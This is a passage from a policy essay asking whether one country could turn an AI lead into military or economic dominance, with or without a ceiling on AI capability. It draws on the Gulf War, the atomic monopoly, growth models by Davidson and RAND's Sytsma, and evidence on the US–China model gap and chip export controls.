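The 1991 Gulf War is closer to what people fear from AI, since the coalition's technological lead was only a few decades and both armies had tanks, aircraft and missiles. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner credits this result to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

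The military analyst Stephen Biddle disputes this account of the war in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). The US Marines fought mainly in tanks of 1960s design but lost fewer tanks than the Army did, the opposite of what we would expect if better tanks explained the low losses. In mock battles at the Army's desert training centre in California, units with the advanced M1A1 tank almost always lost to a skilled opponent simulating the Soviet-made T-72s that Iraq used.

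Biddle argues that technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. Even the elite Republican Guard put its tanks behind loose piles of sand, which revealed their positions and didn't stop shells. Its forward posts failed to warn the main force of an attack. In one battle, an American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to enemy fire. Biddle thinks that if the defenders had dug in properly and kept watch, coalition casualties would probably have been at least as high as planners had feared.

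Biddle accepts that technology mattered. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he reports that American losses in computer re-creations of the same battle rose about tenfold when he took away the advanced equipment. The paper replies to critics including Daryl Press, who held that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough for a rout. Biddle answers that Press had explained why the victory was one-sided, when the question was why the winners lost so few people.

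Press could be right about one-sided victories, though, and those may be what matters most to a power seeking dominance. Low losses also matter, because a government that expects them is more willing to start a war. If Biddle is right about losses, a leader can count on keeping them low only against an incompetent enemy. AI below superintelligence might make such enemies rarer, because a mediocre army could use its advice to dig deeper and post more sentries.

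Iraq was also an unusually easy opponent. It was a middle-sized state without nuclear weapons, and it faced 795,000 coalition troops with no great power fighting on its side.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). It did not use the monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, another large industrial power, partly because of moral and political restraint and partly because it had very few bombs for most of those years.

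An American military study of 1945 estimated that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 atomic bombs, according to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*. The United States didn't have that many until 1948. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Bombers could reach Moscow only from bases in Britain or farther east. The long-range B-36 entered service in 1948 but wasn't fully operational until 1951, after the monopoly had ended.

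More bombs might not have been enough either. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, produced in May 1949 by a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, was the first systematic estimate of how decisive an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would be. The committee concluded that bombing the 70 cities in the plan would not by itself bring surrender or loosen the leadership's hold on the country, and that it would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. The Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had still won the war.

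Kokotajlo cites the Soviet atomic bomb to show how slowly spying helps a follower. The case also shows that a leader can take years to benefit from an invention. The United States knew how to build a bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but its lead in having enough bombs to matter was closer to one year. AI might shorten the design of a new weapon from ten years to one, but the leader would still have to manufacture it, train people to use it and place it within reach of the enemy before the rival caught up.

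### Two industrial states with nuclear weapons

The weaker side in these cases could not have destroyed the stronger side's cities, which limits what the cases can show about the United States and China. The ships and aircraft Kokotajlo cites became obsolete because newer ones could defeat them in battle, but a 40-year-old nuclear warhead that reaches a modern city will still destroy it. Even a 30-year lead need not amount to a strategic monopoly. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and American technology is decades ahead in most fields, yet the United States cannot dictate to North Korea.

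The Gulf War is better evidence for a lesser advantage. It suggests that a skilled military with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can destroy a large conventional army in days, and a leader that could do that to a nuclear power's forces would be well on the way to subnuclear dominance. To turn a head start of a year or two into a lead that large, it would need AI that made military technology advance at least ten times faster, and a rival that couldn't use its own AI to keep up. It would also have to build the new weapons in quantity, which depends on how fast its economy could grow.

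## Could one country outgrow its rivals with AI no better than people?

AI that only matched people could still make an economy grow much faster if there were enough of it, because the supply of human workers would no longer limit growth. It is less clear that this would give one country a permanent lead over the others. Tom Davidson tentatively argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that it might. In a later RAND model, such a lead is possible without an intelligence explosion, but much less likely.

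### More output, more workers, more output

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects AI to make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't do much to get more workers. If AI and robots could do everything that people do, the country could also spend its output on more AI workers, who would then produce more output.

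Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world growth accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, partly because labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. Labour stopped rising with output when richer societies began to have fewer children, and growth per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. AI would restore the link between output and labour. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed growth up much.

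To show how accelerating growth would affect a lead, Davidson uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40 and that *k* is 0.0005. The larger one begins by growing at 3 per cent a year and the smaller one at 2 per cent. After 20 years they have reached 150 and 67, after 30 years 600 and 100, and after 33 years 6,000 and 118. A lead of one and a half times has become a lead of about fifty times. Four months later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it must stop being accurate before then.

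Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to gain nearly all of the world's economy. He estimates that soon after AGI arrives, the stock of robots, factories and other physical capital could double in about a year. If that is right, human-level AI might be enough to produce the necessary growth, and a limit just below superintelligence wouldn't prevent it.

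But the argument requires automating physical work as well as thinking. A million AI engineers could design many factories, but people or robots would still have to build them. Human-level AI, as defined earlier, covers only cognitive work, so a country would also need capable robots in very large numbers. Human-level AI would presumably help design these robots.

### Why half the world's output matters

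Trade complicates the simple version of the argument. If the United States and Britain trade freely, each benefits from the other's growth, and the size of their combined economy is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off while everyone had similar AI, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. With that share, it could stop trading and still be the larger side, which would also give it a strong position in trade negotiations.

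He thinks the leader in AI might outgrow its rivals. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, but it would reach roughly 70 per cent if its economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

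The threshold of one half assumes that all countries turn output into growth equally well. In the equation above, a country with one-third of world output would keep pace with the rest of the world if its *k* were twice as high. It could achieve this with better AI or by making much fuller use of the same AI. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo suggested that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow everyone else if it were six months ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or embargoed it. If AI remained no better than people, most of the advantage from such a lead would be ruled out.

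Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson accepts that suddenly cutting off trade would be expensive, and imagines output falling by two thirds everywhere. He thinks a country might still accept this loss, or separate its economy gradually, because very fast growth would soon make up for it.

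That depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a fall to one-third of its size in about 19 months. At 6 per cent a year, still remarkable growth for a rich country, recovery takes almost 19 years. Few governments would accept that for a distant economic victory. Davidson also acknowledged in the online discussion that a company like ASML might hold out for a large share of the profits, since it could wait a few months and deal with a rival AI developer instead. If AI could get no better than people, such a company would probably have several equally good customers to choose from.

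Members of a winning bloc might also have doubts, because if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single national government could forbid part of its economy from breaking away.

### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

Davidson considers the spread of technology to rivals the most serious objection. Copying a discovery is usually easier than making it, which is one reason Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. When a company sells access to its AI, foreign developers can train their own models on its answers,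 and anyone who buys a robot or a phone can take it apart to learn how it works.

A government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from making some of their most profitable sales. AI that thinks well is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots then building the next generation there. American companies might keep much of the profit, but the know-how and the machines would be abroad.

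He therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He sees two main ways this might happen. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its trade, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A ceiling on AI capability would make the effort harder because followers with AI as good as the leader's could also copy much faster, as Davidson and Kokotajlo agreed.

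However, incomes can diverge even as technology spreads. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports that income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times now, though industrial technology has since reached the whole world. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the same project, models an economy in which machines take over more tasks as automation gets cheaper. Growth accelerates while other economies trail the leader by a fixed number of years, so the ratio between their incomes rises.

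The faster two economies grow, the larger the gap in output that a fixed delay creates. If a country is five years behind a leader and both grow at 2 per cent a year, its economy is about 10 per cent smaller than the leader's. If both grow at 30 per cent, the leader's economy is 3.7 times as large. For the same delay to produce a hundredfold gap, output would have to grow by about 150 per cent a year. The follower in this example stays five years behind, so its relative weakness lasts only as long as the fast growth does. A leader that wanted to exploit the gap would have to act before growth slowed.

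### RAND's model of two rival blocs

The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, explains more exactly when a lead fades and when it grows. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically. His model tracks four gaps between two blocs, a leader and a follower.

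| Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Technology (*x*) | How productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI |
| Deployment (*z*) | How much AI labour the economy uses |
| Hardware (*h*) | The chips, data centres and energy available to run AI |
| Capital (*κ*) | Other machinery, buildings and equipment per person |

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income, *y*, combines three of the others:

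*y* = 0.3*κ* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

The gaps then change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = φ + λ_x · *x* + β · *z*
- change in *z* = ξ + ρ · *x* + λ_z · *z* − τ · (*z* − *h*)
- change in *h* = ψ + μ · *y* + λ_h · *h*

In the first line, using more AI gives the leader experience that improves its technology, with strength β. In the second, better technology leads to wider use, with strength ρ. In the third, a richer leader buys more hardware, with strength μ. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.

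The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower copies, catches up or builds its own data centres. If λ_x is −0.14, half of a technology lead disappears in about five years. The term with τ applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run (*z* > *h*). It then holds deployment back, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

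Capital either adjusts to the income gap at once or closes 7 to 12 per cent of the distance each year. Slow adjustment delays the growth of a lead but can't reverse it when hardware is plentiful.

### Three ways for a lead to grow

The best-known way for one country to outgrow its rivals is an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma represents with a positive λ_x. The better the leader's technology is, the faster it pulls ahead, even after accounting for what the follower copies. A ceiling on AI's abilities would eventually stop this self-improvement, but an explosion could still take the leader from today's AI to the ceiling.

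Sytsma also describes a deployment flywheel, which doesn't need AI that improves itself. Wider use improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. When hardware is plentiful, this makes a lead grow if

β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z

The left side measures how strongly the gaps reinforce each other, and the right side measures how quickly they close. In Sytsma's flywheel example, one unit of AI labour is about as productive as one person. The technology and deployment gaps close quickly (λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2), but they reinforce each other strongly (β and ρ are both 0.9). The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. In his "scaling wall" example, the gaps close slightly faster (both λs are −0.25) and reinforce each other weakly (β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1). The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades.

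Hardware is likely to run short as the leader uses more AI. The condition for growth then becomes

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

In a reinvestment loop, a country spends income on hardware to run more AI. Experience with that AI improves its technology, which raises its income further. A chip shortage slows the leader down, but it also protects the leader's advantage if the follower can't afford as many chips.

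| Sytsma's example | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Near-human flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: lead grows | 0.09 against 0.02: lead grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: lead grows | 0.01 against 0.015: lead fades |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: lead fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: lead fades |

The lead in the middle row would grow without end if chips were unlimited, but it slowly shrinks when chips are scarce.

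Scarce hardware also slows the flywheel. Sytsma's numbers imply that the gaps in the flywheel example would eventually double about once a year with plentiful hardware, but only every four and a half years when it is scarce. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the leader's advantage, so a threefold lead becomes ninefold and then 81-fold. Real economies would be unlikely to keep this up for long, and Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would settle at a very large but finite size.

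The AI in the flywheel example may be near-human, but the example assumes extraordinarily fast learning. With β at 0.9, if a leader used twice as much AI as its rival, its technology would pull ahead by a further 87 per cent in a year from experience alone, before any copying. With β at 0.2, as in the "stable gap" example, the figure is 15 per cent. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either β or ρ, and lets both vary from 0 to 1.

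A ceiling would weaken this learning as well as prevent an explosion, because a state couldn't use its experience to train AI beyond the permitted level. But β would stay above zero, since the technology gap also includes factories, medicines and machines, which a state with more AI workers could keep improving. If β did fall to zero and λ_x were negative, every lead in the model would fade, for almost any values in the ranges Sytsma used.

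### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values and counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. A leader with 100 times the follower's income that spent a tenth of it on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

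The gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs, or about half. Of these, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. The reinvestment loop produced the gap in 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel alone produced it in only 2. The flywheel's count is so low mainly because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

These totals make reaching the hundredfold gap without an explosion look even rarer than it was, because fewer runs had no explosion. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about three-eighths of the 4,000 runs, or 1,500, should have had no explosion. By this calculation, which is not in his report, roughly 5 per cent of these runs reached the gap, compared with almost 80 per cent of the runs with an explosion.

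| | Approximate runs | Reached a 100-fold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an intelligence explosion | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Without one | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

This is encouraging for supporters of a ceiling, since preventing an explosion removes most of the extreme outcomes. But these shares aren't probabilities. They depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, which he made wide to explore possibilities about which there is little or no evidence. He also treated every value in a range as equally likely and independent of the others. The upper limit of 0.50 for λ_x is based on rough assumptions, including that a quarter of the leader's faster progress in software would survive copying. If the limit had been 0.10, three-quarters of the runs would have had no explosion, instead of three-eighths.

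A hundredfold gap is also a very demanding test. In about 28 per cent of all runs, the lead was growing but hadn't reached that size after 20 years. The leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, which would hardly worry a great power. But many of these leads would keep growing, and a government that could see this might act before the gap got much larger.

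A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast-moving capital, the share of runs in which the gap reached 100-fold rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one. The share in which the lead eventually faded stayed near 20 per cent, so a longer head start could enlarge a growing lead but rarely determined whether the lead grew.

### Stopping a leader late

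A lead that grows slowly gives the follower time to respond. In an online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to reach a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. With the fastest explosions, reaching that gap took about three years.

Sytsma tested two responses, both of which began only once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented the hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

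| Response | Strength | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well without an explosion because it interrupts the reinvestment loop in several places at once. Even when strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years, compared with 1.3 years in an explosion.

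Sytsma generally advises acting early, since a weak response to a small gap can do more than a strong response to a large one. In the runs without an explosion, however, strong denial prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial did, and its effect depended relatively little on timing while the gap was still fairly small. If there is a ceiling on AI capability, a government worried about a rival might therefore have some room to wait, provided it could act forcefully later.

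That is a large proviso, because by the time the response begins, the follower has one-fifth of the leader's income and must somehow restrict the leader's supply of chips. It could do this only if it, or countries willing to help it, controlled something the leader couldn't yet make. The follower could also threaten force, which the model doesn't include.

### If some work still needs people

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. This is his most important assumption for judging a ceiling, because some ceilings would make it false. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, is meant to stop progress well before AI can do everything that people do. A treaty that forbade only superintelligence might still allow AI to replace all human workers.

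In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption and finds that decisive advantages remain possible. Extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work, but this effect disappears as AI comes to dominate the workforce. However, the version he presents covers only cases where AI is a fairly good, if imperfect, substitute for people. It leaves out cases where some essential work still needs a person, however much AI is available.

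If people must still do some of the work, that work limits how much output can grow. Suppose that people must do a tenth of all work, in fixed proportion to the rest, and that AI does everything else for free. Moving every worker into the human tenth could raise output at most tenfold, unless the human work became more productive. A leading country could get far richer than one without AI, but more chips alone would never give it a hundredfold lead. A follower that automated the same tasks later would reach the same tenfold limit.

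In an earlier RAND study, economic growth depended heavily on whether AI could replace people. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps human workers and researchers, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them and copy itself. Across 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World. By 2045, the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large.

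A few extreme runs pull that average up. The median difference in growth was 2.6 percentage points, which over 20 years would make the Agent World economy only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of compute.

The two RAND studies measure different things. The 2025 study compares two possible futures for one advanced economy, with no rival and no copying between countries. But if one state fully automated while its rival kept AI as a tool, and no technology passed between them, the study's figures would suggest a lead of two to four times after 20 years, far short of a hundredfold. One reason for the difference is that the 2025 model makes new ideas harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The 2026 model leaves out this effect, so its gaps can reinforce one another for two decades without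 weakening.

The earlier study supports the worry that the number of AI workers can matter more than their intelligence. The two factors that best explained the difference in growth were how many AI workers a given amount of compute could support and the share of its output a country invested in compute. A country could increase both without building a superintelligence, though MIRI's draft would restrict research into running AI more efficiently.

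Rapid growth also depended on AI replacing nearly all human researchers. Economies where AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World, while those with more than 90 per cent AI researchers eventually grew tens of percentage points faster. A ceiling that keeps people essential to research would probably prevent the most explosive growth.

A cautious estimate published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, is that AI would raise American output by 5.4 per cent after ten years if productivity grows strongly. Output in emerging markets would rise by 3.0 to 3.5 per cent, so American output would grow by only about 2 per cent relative to theirs. The estimate may be much too low for AI that can work by itself for days at a time, but it shows how little the American lead would change if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

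The country that outgrows its rivals need not be the one that leads in AI today. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates competition between the United States and China, and finds that the United States keeps a steady lead while AI assists human workers. In the simulation, once AI produces things by itself, growth depends more on how many AI agents each country has and how capable they are, and China gains ground. If a ceiling on AI made agents equally capable in both countries, the countries could still differ in how many agents they had and how well their economies used them. In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) likewise expect that catching up will depend less on access to AI than on capacity for poorer countries.

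### An economic lead is not yet domination

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't by itself allow a country to coerce others, and he leaves open how it might become military or political power. A leader with even three times its rival's output could build more drones, missiles and data centres every year, and over a decade or two that might bring it close to subnuclear dominance. But it would have to spend the money on them, and its rival would notice the build-up before it was complete.

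Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, as North Korea has already shown. When Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson agreed that he had overlooked it. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. But he was thinking of technology near its ultimate limits, such as tiny robots that double in number every month, and that technology would probably take much longer to develop if AI were no better than people.

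## Would rivals under the same ceiling draw level?

A ceiling on AI capability would stop the leading country at a fixed point and let others catch up. In most tests in 2026, China's best models were about four to eight months behind America's, so the two countries could soon have equally good AI, though they could still have very different amounts of it. Competition would shift to chips, electricity, robots and factories, and to how widely each country uses its AI.

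### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of capability. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The best Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. At hacking, it matched an Anthropic model released four months before it.

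Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July, and observers disagreed about how close it came to the leading American models. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well below the newest American models at hacking.

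Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". One of its measures is Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Elbaum (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the American lead there had shrunk from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. The best models score around 1,500 on Arena, so a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time.

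But many of the questions people ask are too easy to separate the best models. The gap widens on harder work, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

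The best American model on the last two tests was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organisations. A comparison of public models would have left it out and understated the American lead.

Mowshowitz also thinks that AI now advances more each month than it used to. A six-month gap may therefore mean a bigger difference in ability than it did two years ago. Under a ceiling, though, a leader already at the limit would make no further progress in those months. If a treaty had fixed the ceiling at GPT-5.2's level in December 2025, Z.ai could have reached it by June 2026.

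### How a follower catches up

Reaching any given level of capability takes less compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, took about a sixth as much and scored considerably higher on Epoch's index. If the compute needed keeps falling like this, each year more countries will be able to reach a fixed ceiling, although a treaty that also restricted research into better training methods would slow them down.

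Followers also train their models on answers from the leader's models, a technique known as distillation. Elbaum argues that this lets Chinese companies skip much of the costly work of training a model from scratch, and so makes American chip export controls less effective. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

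A model trained mainly by distillation, which means imitating another model's outputs, will struggle to overtake its teacher. That is a serious handicap in an open-ended race, but under a ceiling the follower only has to match the leader. But distillation doesn't replace all of the work. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier in post-training, which refines a model's behaviour, than in pre-training, the long first stage that uses most of the compute.

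Espionage could work faster still, because a stolen copy of a model is as good as the original. Arbel and Tokson think that companies' data centres are easier to break into than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, so theft could make two countries' AI equally good overnight without changing how much of it either could use.

Some ceilings would make catching up harder. Even DeepSeek-V3.1 took more than three times the training compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, so under the treaty China probably could not train a model to match the American ones already in use. China would then stay behind unless the treaty's council licensed some larger runs or the United States shared its models. China might well refuse to sign on those terms. A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem, but inspectors would find capability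 much harder to measure than training compute.

### Who has more of what?

If both countries had equally good models, the number of AI workers each could run would depend mostly on its compute, and the United States has much more. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, more than 80 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap between the two countries' total compute is probably much smaller than that, because Chinese developers deliberately use less compute. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence describe this as a different approach to AI, in which companies may give up some performance for efficiency.

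American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That comparison leaves out public money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* cites an estimate that China's government spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

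A ceiling might increase the American advantage at first. Companies would no longer need their chips to train more capable models, and could use them to run more copies of the models they already had.

China is ahead in most of the physical resources. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it generates twice as much electricity as the United States, where some state governments are resisting new data centres. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, The Next Web reports. The largest maker of small civilian drones, DJI, is Chinese, so China already has many of the factories and suppliers it would need to make military drones in large numbers.

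### What is five times as much compute worth?

Suppose two states use the same model and one has five times as much compute. The state with more compute can run five times as many AI workers, but it will produce five times as much only if those workers do all the work.

Suppose a weapons project takes the smaller state 100 days, with 50 days of design and calculation by AI and 50 days of tests, deliveries of materials and work by people. If the AI work can be divided evenly among five times as many AI workers, the larger state finishes that part in 10 days. The rest still takes 50 days, so the whole project takes 60. Running projects one after another, the larger state can finish 1.67 times as many in a year.

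If *w* is the share of the original time taken by physical work, the gain from five times the compute is

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/5)

Even unlimited compute could not raise the gain above 1/*w*, which is 2 in this example.

Now add a third state, with no more compute than the smallest but enough laboratories, robots and factories to do physical work three times as fast. Its gain is

1 / (*w*/3 + (1 − *w*))

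The table compares both states with the smallest one.

| Share of time taken by physical work | Five times the compute | Three times the physical capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The state with more compute stays ahead until physical work takes up about 55 per cent of the time. Beyond that, the state with more factories wins, although it has only a fifth as many AI workers.

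These numbers are invented, and real states run many projects at once. Running projects in parallel helps when the delay comes only from waiting, since five times as many AI workers can monitor five metal fatigue tests at once, even if each takes a month. But the state would also need five times as many test rigs, so equipment would again be the limit.

Hacking involves very little physical work, so a fivefold lead in compute might give nearly a fivefold advantage in it. Making drones and missiles is mostly physical work, so the same lead might help less. The United States and China could therefore each have the advantage in a different kind of conflict, even with the same AI.

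### The American controls on chips

The United States has tried to protect its lead in compute by restricting chip exports, though not consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the rules, replacing a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

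In November, BIS acted to stop Chinese companies getting round the controls by using American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or risk further export restrictions.

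The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full capacity, these chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in about two months, so the rule leaves room for modest training projects. A country under a ceiling would want its chips mainly to run AI workers, and doing that for a large economy takes far more chips.

Chinese developers were already reporting trouble a week after the rule took effect. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The work fell behind schedule partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could now delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year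 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months.

A follower that releases models less often falls further behind on average, even if each new model is no further behind at release than before. Suppose every Moonshot model is six months behind on the day it comes out. If the company releases a model every six months, it is 6 to 12 months behind, or 9 on average. If it releases one every year, it is 6 to 18 months behind, or 12 on average. China as a whole would fall behind by less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

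Under a ceiling, delays of this kind would only postpone when Chinese models drew level. But a chip shortage could leave China with fewer AI workers than the United States long after that. The shortage might even increase the number of American AI workers, since The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

### Can a lead in chips last?

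Arbel and Tokson argue that a country that gets ahead in an AI race gains only a temporary advantage, because knowledge about AI spreads so quickly. DeepSeek, for example, had a rival to OpenAI's o1 only four months after o1 was released. To win permanently, a country would have to use its brief lead to conquer its competitor or destroy the competitor's ability to do AI research.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Both technologies depend on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how that engineers can't easily write down. They contrast these with AI, whose advances spread through published papers, online access to models and the hiring of rivals' researchers.

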